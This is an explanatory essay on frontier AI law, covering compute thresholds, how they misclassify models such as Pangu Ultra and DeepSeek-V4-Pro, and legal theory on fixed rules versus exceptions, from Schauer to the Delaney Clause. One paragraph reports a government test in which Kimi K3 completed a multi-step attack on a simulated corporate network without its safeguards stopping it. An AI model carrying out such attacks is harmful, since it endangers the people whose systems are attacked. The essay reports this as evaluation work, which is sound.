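# Fixed Thresholds and Case-by-Case Exceptions in Frontier AI Law

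## Legal thresholds, exceptions and training compute

Frontier AI law consists of the statutes, regulations and bills that put duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers usually set a numerical threshold, most often for the amount of computation used to train a model, and require developers whose models exceed it to test them, report serious incidents and take other precautions. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in American statutes. A fixed threshold is easy to apply but will misclassify some models, so lawmakers have to choose between applying it anyway and allowing exceptions.

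### Two models near the European line

In April 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei described a language model called Pangu Ultra. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that its training took 1.1 × 10^25 operations, a little above the European threshold. Huawei's own paper, *Pangu Ultra* (Pangu Team, 2025), reports only "competitive" results against DeepSeek-R1, which is not among the 33 models that Epoch AI had placed above the threshold by mid-2025. If both companies had offered their models in Europe, Huawei would have faced the extra duties, but DeepSeek probably would not have, even though its model was about as good.

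A year later DeepSeek released a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The figures in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) imply that the main training run used about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3 percent below the threshold. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the model in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, an OpenAI model from eight months earlier, and better than any other Chinese model CAISI had evaluated.

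A capable model is not necessarily dangerous, and CAISI did not find that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was a threat. The later *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a test of a more clearly dangerous ability. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was set to attack a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small, weakly protected systems. The assessment gives no figure for Kimi K3's training compute. But if a developer built a model with this ability, or a more dangerous one, using as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a law based only on the European threshold would cover Pangu Ultra but not that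 model.

In law, a bright-line rule depends on a fact that people can check without judging whether the rule's purpose is served in the case at hand. A rule for models trained with more than 10^25 operations is an example, and 10^25 is its threshold. A standard applies the purpose or value directly, as when a court asks whether a risk was "unreasonable". Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, contained both, as the Institute for Law & AI describes in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Its main definition covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", so applying it required an opinion on how well a model performed and how much harm could follow. Until the Commerce Department wrote something more detailed, developers were to use a placeholder of 10^26 operations, which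 they could check with arithmetic.

The threshold is over-inclusive because it catches Pangu Ultra, although the reason for the rule seems to be absent there. It is also under-inclusive because it misses the imagined dangerous model, where that reason is present. Both errors arise because the threshold measures training compute rather than danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) explained that more computation tends to lower a model's loss (the error in its predictions), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. None of these links is perfect, and they called the result a "very crude proxy". Most risks also rise gradually while a threshold cuts at one point, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor had requested. Better measurement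 would not solve this problem.

Moving the threshold would not classify both models correctly, because any threshold low enough to cover the model at 9.7 × 10^24 operations would also cover Pangu Ultra. A standard could do so if whoever applied it judged both models correctly.

### Six ways to soften a line

Lawmakers who want a threshold without all of its errors have several devices to choose from.

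| Device | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-limited exception | Releases a case only where the reason for the rule is absent | Heim and Koessler would let a developer relax its security measures after showing that its model stays below a set level of capability |
| Categorical exemption | Excludes a whole class in advance | US workplace rules partly exempt businesses with at most ten employees from keeping injury logs |
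| Waiver | An authority, on application, permits someone not to follow the rule | A university obtains leave to train one large model without filing the usual reports (an invented case) |
| Rebuttable presumption | The law draws a conclusion from a fact unless the affected party proves otherwise | Above 10^25 operations, EU law presumes "high impact capabilities", and the developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk |
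| Second condition | Adds a further test, joined to the threshold by "and" or "or" | A California bill covered models above 10^26 operations that also cost more than $100 million to train |
| Power to move the line | Lets officials change the number without a new statute | The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure |

"Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission would change the Act's training compute threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of an EU law under powers granted by that law. It has no formula for doing this, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, so the threshold changes only when officials decide to change it.

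California's Senate Bill 1047 first joined its two conditions with "or" and later with "and", which changed the kind of error it guarded against. The state senate's version of May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained on that much computation in 2024. This guarded against under-inclusion, because it would have covered a future model that reached the same performance with less training. The final version, which Governor Newsom vetoed, covered only models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. This guarded against over-inclusion, because it would have exempted models that used a great deal of computation after computation had become cheap.

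It is less clear how many models above 10^26 operations the cost condition would have excluded at the start, because the cost of a training run is harder to agree on than its number of operations. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, it would have excluded none, because a run of 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost at about $70 million, assuming a chip rental rate that they called optimistic. By their estimate, the condition would have excluded models trained with up to roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

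Purpose-limited exceptions, categorical exemptions, waivers, rebuttable presumptions and "and" conditions can exempt a model above the threshold, such as Pangu Ultra, but they can't bring in a dangerous model below it. Only an "or" condition or a lower threshold can do that. Exceptions therefore mainly address over-inclusion, and a law with very generous exceptions can still be badly under-inclusive.

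### Internal and external reasons

Exceptions also differ in why lawmakers grant them. The reason is internal when the case lacks the danger that the rule addresses. For example, if tests showed that Pangu Ultra could not help anyone attack a network or make a weapon, lawmakers would have an internal reason to exempt it from duties aimed at those dangers. The reason is external when the danger remains but lawmakers think some other value outweighs the rule.

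An exemption for national defence is usually external. A military model may be more dangerous than anything on the market, and a government may want it for that reason. The exemption for workplaces with ten employees is also external. Lawmakers chose to spare small firms some paperwork, even though people get hurt there too.

One way to tell internal reasons from external ones is by the evidence needed to settle them. Internal reasons depend on evidence about the model and what it can do, while external reasons depend on evidence about the developer, the use or the benefit, so no test of the model would change the answer.

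A purpose-limited exception rests on an internal reason by definition. Categorical exemptions and waivers can rest on an internal or external reason, and sometimes it is unclear which. Lawmakers might exempt scientific research because experimental models stay inside the laboratory, where they threaten few people (internal), or because the knowledge is valuable enough to justify the threat (external). If the statute does not make the reason clear, an official cannot tell whether the exemption should lapse when a research model turns out to be dangerous.

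Thresholds themselves can mix the two. For Heim and Koessler, one advantage of measuring computation was that it tracks cost, so a high threshold spares start-ups and universities. This builds an external reason into the threshold, which does no harm as long as small developers build only weak models. Bommasani and colleagues doubted that they do, citing DeepSeek as an example of a small organisation that can build influential and potentially risky models.

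### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. This total differs from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

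For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it trains on. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

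Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute is a fifth above the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one. If the developer had stopped training just short of 16.7 trillion tokens, the model would have stayed below the European threshold. A model of the same size would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

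The same calculation applies to the two Chinese models. Pangu Ultra has 135 billion parameters and was trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, which gives 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, in agreement with Epoch AI's estimate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the model uses only 49 billion of them for each token, so the calculation counts only those. With 33 trillion training tokens, the result is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

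That second figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The recitals of the EU Act (the explanatory passages before its articles) also count later work that improves the model before release, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to pre-training compute, and about 14 percent in one large case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3 percent below the threshold. After pre-training, DeepSeek-AI trained a set of specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to combine their skills. Counting that work could well put DeepSeek-V4-Pro above 10^25. A fixed threshold therefore also needs a rule about which compute counts, and that rule decides the outcome for a model this close to the threshold.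 Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count pre-training alone, partly because other companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model and would have to recount each time.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

When the American executive order was still in force, Heim and Koessler gave six reasons for preferring training compute to other measures. Training compute tracks risk, though crudely, and is easy to calculate. A developer who reduces it will generally end up with a weaker model, which discourages evasion. It can be estimated before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also rises with a developer's spending.

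For a legislator, the most important advantage of training compute is probably that developers can estimate it before training. Large training runs cost so much that developers plan them in detail, including the number of parameters and tokens. A law can therefore require precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model. Better measures of danger come too late for that. As Bommasani and colleagues observed, developers can obtain test results only once a model exists, and its effect on the public shows only after release.

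*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by performance, as anything no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is eight months behind, would qualify regardless of its training compute, but nobody could have known that before it was trained.

The claim that outsiders can check a model's training compute has held up less well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that regulators relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means of verifying them. When a developer publishes too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's test scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They can distinguish a small model from a huge one, but are too imprecise to determine whether a model within a few percent of a legal threshold is above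 or below it.

Supporters of compute thresholds have mostly proposed a limited role for them. Heim and Koessler treated the threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and argued that the safeguards required of a developer should depend on what that examination finds. Bommasani and colleagues concluded in 2025 that training compute should not be used alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats it as an example of a proxy becoming unreliable, because developers can now get more capability from less training, while *Beyond Training* (2026) still calls it a useful pre-screen at the training stage.

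There are three main views on what officials should do when a threshold misclassifies a model. One is that they should apply the threshold without exceptions, because any exception invites argument and pressure to widen it. Another is that they should exempt a model if the danger behind the rule is absent, but for no other reason. The third is that neither approach is always right, and lawmakers should compare the harm from a fixed threshold's errors with the burden of judging cases one by one.

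## The case for thresholds without exceptions

Supporters of thresholds without exceptions accept that a threshold misclassifies some cases. They argue that officials with the power to correct those errors would make worse ones, or that the power to correct them belongs to someone else. Most of their texts predate frontier AI and concern courts and statutes in general, but the reasoning applies with little change to a threshold such as 10^25 operations.

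### Rules as entrenched generalisations

Lawyers call a judge a "formalist", usually as a criticism, for following the wording of a rule even when the result is silly. In *Formalism* (1988), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that a judge who never does this isn't following rules at all. He extended the argument in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991).

Every rule generalises. A state that wants responsible drivers sets the driving age at sixteen, knowing that some fifteen-year-olds are responsible and some adults are not. An official can treat the age limit as transparent, applying the reason behind it and licensing a careful fifteen-year-old, or as opaque, refusing the licence because the applicant is fifteen. Schauer calls a generalisation "entrenched" when officials treat it as opaque, and on his account a rule exists only to the extent that they do. He cites *United States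 v. Locke* (1985), in which a badly drafted statute required people to file a claim "before December 31". The plaintiffs filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court held that they were too late.

A rule changes an outcome only when following it gives a different result from following the reason behind it. If a developer trains a plainly dangerous model with 10^26 operations, an official who knew the purpose of the European threshold, but not the threshold itself, would still want to regulate the model. The threshold makes a difference for a model like Pangu Ultra, where the two conflict. If officials may exempt any model to which the reason doesn't apply, and bring in any model to which it does, they will decide every case as they would with no threshold. The number is then only a rule of thumb for what they will probably conclude. Schauer therefore held that rigidity, "even in the face of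 applications that would ill serve its purpose", is what makes something a rule.

Schauer thought that letting officials treat a rule's purpose as the real rule only raises the same problem again. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park to keep the park quiet, and wants quiet so that residents can enjoy themselves. A local Olympic champion comes home with a popular president who cannot walk, and the park is the only place for their motorcade. Quiet is a reason to keep the cars out, but the residents' enjoyment is a reason to let them in. If officials may set aside the wording to serve its purpose, they may also set aside that purpose to serve a deeper one, and so on without end. In AI law, an official who could exempt a model because it is weak might next exempt a strong one because its developer is careful, and then a risky one because it is useful. Schauer did allow that a legal system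 can stop at the first purpose and forbid officials to go deeper, but that purpose then works as a rule.

This explains what a rule is, but not why anyone would want one. Schauer wrote that rules "doom decisionmaking to mediocrity", because an official who must ignore relevant facts can never do better than one who weighs all of them correctly, and will sometimes do worse.

His argument for accepting that drawback rests on what he called jurisdiction, the authority to decide a question. Veterans want to put up a working truck in the park as a war memorial, and hardly anyone thinks it would do harm. But letting it in requires giving someone the authority to decide which vehicles conflict with the purpose of the ban, and that authority extends to every other vehicle. People who look only at the truck overlook the problems this creates. Whoever holds the authority may choose among several plausible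 purposes (quiet, clean air, safety), may misjudge whether a vehicle serves the one chosen, and may be the wrong person to make the choice at all.

Schauer later illustrated the point with numbers. If officials who always follow a rule get six cases in a thousand wrong, and officials who judge for themselves get ten wrong, the rule is better, even though each of the six errors looks indefensible on its own. A legislator can therefore be right to forbid an official to depart from a rule even when the official would be right to depart from it. Schauer called this the asymmetry of authority. He also recognized that it is hard to put into practice, because few societies will punish someone whose disobedience turned out well. He suggested very heavy penalties for departures that turn out badly, so that officials would depart from a rule only when they were nearly certain they were right.

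A Vermont election dispute shows how the authority to apply a rule can be separated from the authority to excuse someone from it. In July 1986 a state senator named Hunter filed his nominating petition three minutes after the 5 p.m. deadline, and the county clerk refused it. Hunter said that wrong advice from her office had delayed him, and a judge put him back on the ballot. Schauer used the case to ask when a judge has a choice about applying a clear rule. A defender of strict rules could say that the clerk was right to refuse the petition even if Hunter deserved to run, because excusing late petitions was not her job.

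Schauer thought that whether each part of a legal system should work this way depends on the setting and the officials. He described the rules of American law as presumptions that especially strong reasons can overcome.

### Predictability, equal treatment and limits on officials

The most familiar argument for fixed rules is that they are predictable, and Schauer broke predictability into four conditions. People must be able to tell whether their case falls into the rule's category. Officials must see the category the same way, and people must know that they do. The category must have boundaries that few people dispute. The rule must treat everything inside the category alike.

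For most models, a compute threshold meets all four. A developer planning a run of 10^24 or 10^27 operations knows which duties will apply. Near the threshold, it can be unclear which operations count, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. However, an exception for harmless models would create uncertainty for every model above the threshold, because each developer could argue that its model is harmless.

Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia (1989) valued predictability so much that he wrote, in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules*, that even a bad rule is sometimes better than no rule. He cared at least as much about equal treatment. He observed that children will accept a ban on afternoon television, or on all television, but not one that spares a sibling. A court that weighs nine factors in one case and ten in the next will struggle to persuade the loser that the extra factor mattered. The European Commission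 would have the same problem if it exempted Pangu Ultra from the full duties but applied them to a rival's model of the same size. It would have to justify the difference with test results that the rival might dispute or never see.

Scalia's less obvious point was that a rule constrains the judge who announces it. He has to follow it even when he dislikes the result, whereas a judge who rules for one side "on balance" can rule the other way next time, and critics will find it very hard to prove an inconsistency. The rule also gives the judge some protection, because it takes less courage to free a hated defendant by citing a settled rule than by saying that the trial was, all things considered, unfair. A regulator who must tell a company with powerful friends that its new model falls under the law would benefit from the same protection.

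Scalia was writing about judge-made law, and he agreed with Aristotle that personal discretion should govern where nobody can frame an exact rule. Lawson and Calabresi (2014), in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Law*, objected that his preference for rules fits the US Constitution poorly, because so many of its central provisions are standards. Their objection concerns what the Constitution requires and leaves open whether legislators who are free to choose should prefer a rule.

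Officials may also judge badly because they are looking at one case. Sherwin's *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006) sets out this argument, drawing on a later article by Schauer. A vivid case makes people overestimate how common such cases are, and a judge wants a result that seems fair to the people in the room. The cases that reach a court are also unrepresentative. When a rule gives the right result 99 percent of the time, the people it treats badly are the most likely to sue, and a judge who sees mostly them may decide that a very good rule needs changing. Requests for exemption from a compute threshold would be skewed in the same way, because developers who thought their models harmless would apply and nobody would report the models that the threshold had classified correctly.

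Sherwin accepted most of this but thought that courts have a partial remedy, because judges who read earlier decisions and look for analogies consider more cases than the one in front of them. This remedy depends on a public record of decisions, so it would be weaker for an agency that granted exemptions privately, based on confidential test results.

### One exception and the next

Even a well-judged exception may do harm later. Schauer's "Slippery Slopes" (1985) distinguishes the case being decided, which both sides may agree is harmless, from the "danger case" that opponents fear will follow. Opponents of an exemption for Pangu Ultra can therefore accept that it would hurt no one and still worry about how later officials will use the precedent. Tests showing that Pangu Ultra is weak do not address that worry.

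The worry that one exception will lead to others is only as strong as the explanation of how that would happen. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in a series on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, pointed out that it can happen in many ways. *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* describes one in which a precedent has vague limits and judges extend it in steps too small for anyone to resist. Suppose the Commission exempted a model trained with 1.07 × 10^25 operations because it was only slightly above the threshold. A developer with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 would ask for the same treatment, and then one at 1.4 × 10^25, each arguing that its model was only slightly larger than the last one exempted.

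The difficulty of applying a test can also start a slippery slope. Volokh's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* notes that a test requiring a lot of fact-finding is burdensome and prone to error, so officials may abandon it for something simpler. This does not always lead to more exceptions, because officials may instead drop the exception and return to the plain rule. In Volokh's example, the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to the constitutional protection of speech, partly because the test for obscenity seemed so hard to apply.

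*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) stressed that one justified decision makes another more likely without making it inevitable. *Living on a Slippery Slope* (LaFollette, 2005) was more hostile to slippery-slope arguments, complaining that they sway people even when the details are vague or missing. Both criticisms apply here, where the argument is a prediction about how officials behave. Without records of how actual exemption programmes have developed, it is the weakest argument for strict thresholds.

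### Stating the exceptions in the rule

In *The Real Rules Have No Exceptions*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, Achmiz (2019) uses an example from personal habits to argue that exceptions to rules are a fiction. A person resolves to eat no cookies, then finds the best cookies in the state. Many people would eat them as an exception and suppose that the old rule still stood. Achmiz argues that whatever made these cookies seem special will come up again, so the person is already following a longer rule, perhaps "no cookies unless the chance is rare". In Achmiz's view, the person should either adopt that rule openly or turn the cookies down. Achmiz also recommends keeping rules simple and auditing them from time to time, in case the grounds for exceptions have gradually loosened.

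For lawmakers, this is more advice about drafting than an argument for strictness. If officials would in practice exempt any developer who proved that its model was weak, then the law is "10^25 operations, unless the developer proves that the model is weak", and legislators should debate and vote on those words. A statute with twenty written exemptions could satisfy Achmiz, provided it was no more complicated than necessary. Schauer's question was who may change the rule. He thought that rules have little or no role when the same person makes and follows them, as someone on a diet does, and his question hardly arises there.

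A reader of the essay replied that a simple rule with a few remembered exceptions can be easier to use than the full rule. Astrophysicists, for example, calculate with Newton's law of gravity and switch to relativity near black holes. Relativity is more accurate, but it is harder to apply and usually gives almost the same answer. Achmiz answered that "relativity, plus the criteria for when Newton will do" is then the actual rule, and it has no exceptions. That is logically correct, but people often manage better with a short rule and a list of exceptions than with one complete formula, so a legislature that wants a usable law has good reason to write it that way.

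The physics example works because astrophysicists agree on where Newton's law breaks down, but regulators do not agree on when a model above the threshold is harmless. Achmiz conceded in the same discussion that people sometimes cannot spell out their grounds for an exception without losing information. The full rule is then something like "these rules, plus my judgement". Stating this rule has some value because people then know that exceptions may come, but a developer could not use it to work out whether its own model would get one.

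### The Delaney Clause

American food law has contained a strict rule of this kind since 1958. The Delaney Clause forbids officials to approve a food additive once they find that it causes cancer in people or animals, and Congress enacted a parallel clause for colourings in 1960. The clause is a bright-line rule even though it contains no number. Scientists have to judge whether an additive causes cancer, but once it is found to do so, officials may not consider whether it is dangerous in the amounts that people actually consume.

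Arthur Flemming, whose department then included the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), asked Congress not to give his own officials that discretion. He testified that nobody could say what dose of a carcinogen was safe, so officials had no reliable basis for exercising it. If science later supplied one, the department would ask Congress for the power, and elected representatives could examine the evidence before deciding whether to grant it.

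Congress wrote an exception in 1962. The US Department of Justice has explained that the exception allowed animal drugs such as diethylstilbestrol (DES), a carcinogen, because DES passes quickly out of a treated animal and may leave no detectable residue in the meat. Achmiz recommends roughly this approach, in which the legislature restates its rule to include the exception.

In the mid-1980s the FDA tried to make an exception without Congress by accepting additives whose cancer risk was minimal. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) described the result as a "redundant appendage" to the general requirements on food safety. Schauer's theory predicts this redundancy, because a ban that is waived whenever the risk is small adds nothing to officials' existing duty to check that additives are safe.

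In August 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although it had found that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists estimated that users' lifetime cancer risk was at most one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. If all of the roughly 240 million people then in the United States had faced those risks, the orange dye would almost certainly have caused no cancers, and the red dye about 27 over their lifetimes. The FDA claimed an inherent authority to disregard risks this small, under the old legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

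The advocacy group Public Citizen sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumed that the risk figures were right and agreed that the risks were trivial, yet ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance". The judges noted that eating one peanut with the permitted level of a mould toxin every 250 days carries about nine times the risk of the red dye. But Congress had told the FDA to weigh several factors for every hazard except cancer, and a House committee had rejected almost the same exception when scientists proposed it in 1960.

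The judges recognised that their ruling could make people less safe. They imagined a manufacturer who is barred from using a dye with a one in 20 million risk of cancer and switches to one that does not cause cancer but has a one in 10 million risk of some other toxic effect.

The case also suggests that officials who cannot make exceptions may instead use their discretion in deciding whether the facts trigger the rule. The FDA later appeared to back away from its finding that the dyes caused cancer in animals, which had triggered the ban. Under a compute threshold, the equivalent would be an argument about which operations count. When the cosmetics industry asked the Supreme Court to take the case, the Department of Justice opposed the request in its brief in *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen*, although the FDA had lost. The Court declined to hear the case.

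The result was stranger for pesticides, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could permit a carcinogenic residue on raw crops if the pesticide's benefits outweighed its risks, but the Delaney Clause appeared to ban such residues in processed food. In 1988 the EPA announced that it would overlook negligible risks in processed food too. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, refused to allow this for four pesticides, again because the clause's wording made no exception for negligible risks.

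Congress then took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which put raw and processed food under a single standard, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. The clause stayed in force for other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the food colouring Red No. 3 because high doses cause cancer in male rats, although it said the mechanism does not operate in humans.

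Supporters of strict rules can cite part of this history. The courts left the decision to Congress, as Flemming had wanted, and Congress eventually made it. If the FDA and the EPA had won, unelected officials would have rewritten a famous public health law on their own authority. But Congress corrected the rule only for pesticides, and it did so by replacing the bright line with a standard.

### Results that the rule's purpose condemns

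In the dye case, judges applied a safety law in a way they thought might reduce safety. Anyone who defends thresholds without exceptions has to defend results like that one. Because the law's purpose is what makes the result look wrong, they have to argue instead that strict application produces fewer errors across all cases, such as six in a thousand rather than ten. Schauer made those figures up to illustrate the reasoning. Whether they are realistic for AI regulators depends on how often those regulators would misjudge a model and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

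Compute thresholds also have a problem that the Delaney Clause mostly avoids. When the clause errs, it is usually on the side of caution, and consumers lose something like a shade of lipstick. A compute threshold can also miss a dangerous model, and officials who may consider only the number must then leave that model alone. Giving them discretion might not solve this because, as Schauer noted, extending a rule to a case its words don't cover seems to claim more authority than exempting a case they do. Supporters of strict thresholds can reply that legislators should change a threshold that works badly, but that takes time. Congress acted four years after *Les v. Reilly*, whereas Pangu Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro appeared about a year apart.

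## The case for exceptions limited to the rule's reasons

Congress took years to repair the Delaney Clause for pesticides. Under an older approach, whoever applies a law may correct it in a particular case, as long as the correction follows from the law's purpose. Supporters of this approach can accept much of what Schauer wrote about the dangers of discretion. They reply that an official who may consider only whether the danger behind the rule is absent has far less discretion than one who may weigh every consideration.

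### Equity and lapsed reasons

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle gave the classic account of equity, the correction of a law that goes wrong because it is general. On some subjects, no general rule is right in every case, so lawmakers choose one that is right in most cases, knowing it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle blamed neither the lawmakers nor the law, because the error comes from the variety of human affairs. When a case arises that the lawmakers did not foresee, the person judging it should supply "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". He compared this to the lead rulers that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

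Aristotle's test allows more exceptions than a purpose-limited approach does. If European legislators had known about Pangu Ultra in advance, they might have exempted it because it was weak, or because they wanted more Chinese companies to offer models in Europe. A purpose-limited exception would allow only the first ground, because the second doesn't come from the rule's purpose.

Lawyers later put a narrower version of the idea into a Latin maxim, *cessante ratione legis, cessat ipsa lex*. California wrote it into its Civil Code. Adams Stirling's *Maxims of Jurisprudence* gives the text as "When the reason of a rule ceases, so should the rule itself." The next section of the Code adds that where the reason is the same, the rule should be the same. Applied to a compute threshold, the first maxim would exempt Pangu Ultra, and the second would cover a dangerous model trained with slightly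 less compute. But under the Code, the maxims are meant to help people apply its other provisions justly, not to qualify them. A Californian judge therefore can't set aside a clear section of the Code just by citing the maxim.

The maxim is also ambiguous, because a rule can lose its reason entirely or only in a particular case. A wartime ban on lights at night loses its reason for everyone when the war ends, and legislators should then repeal it. A compute threshold might lose its reason for one model but keep it for all the others. That calls for an exception, which is much harder to defend because someone has to decide which models qualify.

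### Vehicles in the park

The no-vehicles rule from the previous section comes from a 1958 debate in the *Harvard Law Review* between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller. Hart argued that the rule plainly covers a car but does not clearly cover or exclude a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car, so judges have to look beyond the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" to settle those cases. Fuller replied with the example of the veterans' truck. He doubted that anyone could decide whether the rule applied to it without asking what the rule was for.

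Deciding whether the toy car is a vehicle requires interpreting the rule. Everyone agrees that the truck is a vehicle, so the veterans who want it let in are asking for an exception. Compute thresholds raise both kinds of question. Deciding whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro's later training counts towards the 10^25 operations requires interpreting the threshold. Pangu Ultra is above the threshold on any count, so the question is whether Huawei should get an exception from the extra duties.

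Suppose the town banned vehicles to prevent noise and injuries. A purpose-limited exception would let the truck in, because nobody will drive it once it is on its pedestal, so it will cause neither. A quiet electric car would not qualify, because it can still run someone over. An ambulance on its way to a heart attack would not qualify either, because it is as loud and dangerous as any other vehicle. The town lets it in because saving a life matters more than the rule's purposes, so the town should provide for ambulances separately.

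Fuller gave another example, a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train, has nodded off upright in his seat. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and settled on a bench but hasn't yet fallen asleep. The law's wording covers the passenger but not the man with the pillow, although its purpose was presumably to keep people from using the station as a bedroom. An exception can excuse the passenger, but it can't extend the law to the other man.

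Lawmakers have to decide how little risk is enough to qualify for an exception. *The Nature of Rules and the Meaning of Meaning* (Greenawalt, 1997) discusses a restaurant that bans dogs to prevent disturbances. Guide dogs hardly ever cause one, but even the best-behaved dog may choke or fall ill. The reason for a rule is probably very weak more often than it is completely absent. This is certainly true of AI models, since no test can prove that a model is unable to do harm. An exception that required zero risk would therefore never apply.

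The restaurant also bans all dogs so that its staff don't have to judge each one's temperament. An exception for guide dogs mostly preserves this advantage, because a waiter can recognise the harness, but an exception for well-behaved dogs would remove it. An exception for harmless models would likewise require the kind of judgement that the compute threshold was supposed to avoid.

### Whether the rule still does anything

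The main objection to purpose-limited exceptions is that they turn the rule into a standard. Schauer took a general version of this argument from the legal scholar Duncan Kennedy. Judges rarely refuse to apply a clear rule, but if they may refuse at all, any case could be an exception. To find out, they have to consider everything that might justify setting the rule aside, even in cases where they end up applying it. On this argument, a regulator who could exempt harmless models would have to assess the danger of every model above the threshold, and the threshold would add nothing.

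Schauer also described how exact and vague laws could become alike over time. American securities law addresses insider trading with both a provision full of exact figures, such as "six months" and 10 percent, and a broad prohibition of fraud. Judges might make exceptions to the exact provision whenever applying it would not serve its purpose, while developing precise sub-rules under the vague one. Eventually the two would be about equally rigid, and the legislature's choice between them would hardly matter. Schauer called this the convergence hypothesis and hoped it was false.

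Kennedy's argument assumes that officials must look for exceptions themselves and that any kind of reason may justify one. Neither assumption holds if developers must apply for an exception and exceptions are limited to the threshold's purpose. If Huawei does not apply, the regulator has nothing to assess and Pangu Ultra stays covered. The model also stays covered if Huawei applies but the test results are inconclusive, whereas under a pure standard the regulator might have to prove that the model was dangerous. The threshold therefore still determines who must produce evidence and who loses when the evidence is poor, which could decide many cases because the technology is hard to test.

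### Rules that yield to strong reasons

Schauer's own answer was a theory he called presumptive positivism. Legal positivists identify law by its source, such as a vote in Congress, rather than by its moral merit. Schauer argued that American judges treat rules from such sources as binding unless there is "a reason of great strength" to depart from them.

He was trying to explain a puzzling pattern of cases. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let Elmer Palmer inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although the will was valid and the statute contained no exception for murderers. But for a long time many other courts let killers inherit, even though the judges knew the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. The Supreme Court also enforced the misdrafted deadline in *Locke*. This pattern would not arise if judges treated rules as absolute,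 since Palmer would have inherited, or if they always did what seemed best, since the other killers would not have. If rules are presumptions, judges will leave somewhat bad results in place and set aside only egregious ones. They do not need a full inquiry each time, because "a casual look, a glimpse, a peek" will usually show that nothing extraordinary is going on.

Schauer's presumptive positivism offers less support for purpose-limited exceptions than it first seems to. Schauer distinguished presumptions about uncertain facts, which evidence can rebut, from presumptions about the strength of reasons, which only a weighty reason can overcome. Presumptive positivism is the second kind. On his account, a rule keeps some force even when the reason for it is absent. Huawei could therefore prove that Pangu Ultra was harmless and still be refused an exception, because making a company test a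 weak model is wasteful but hardly egregious. A purpose-limited exception is closer to a presumption about facts. The law presumes that a model above the threshold is dangerous, and a company that proves otherwise gets the exception. Article 52(2) of the EU AI Act is an example.

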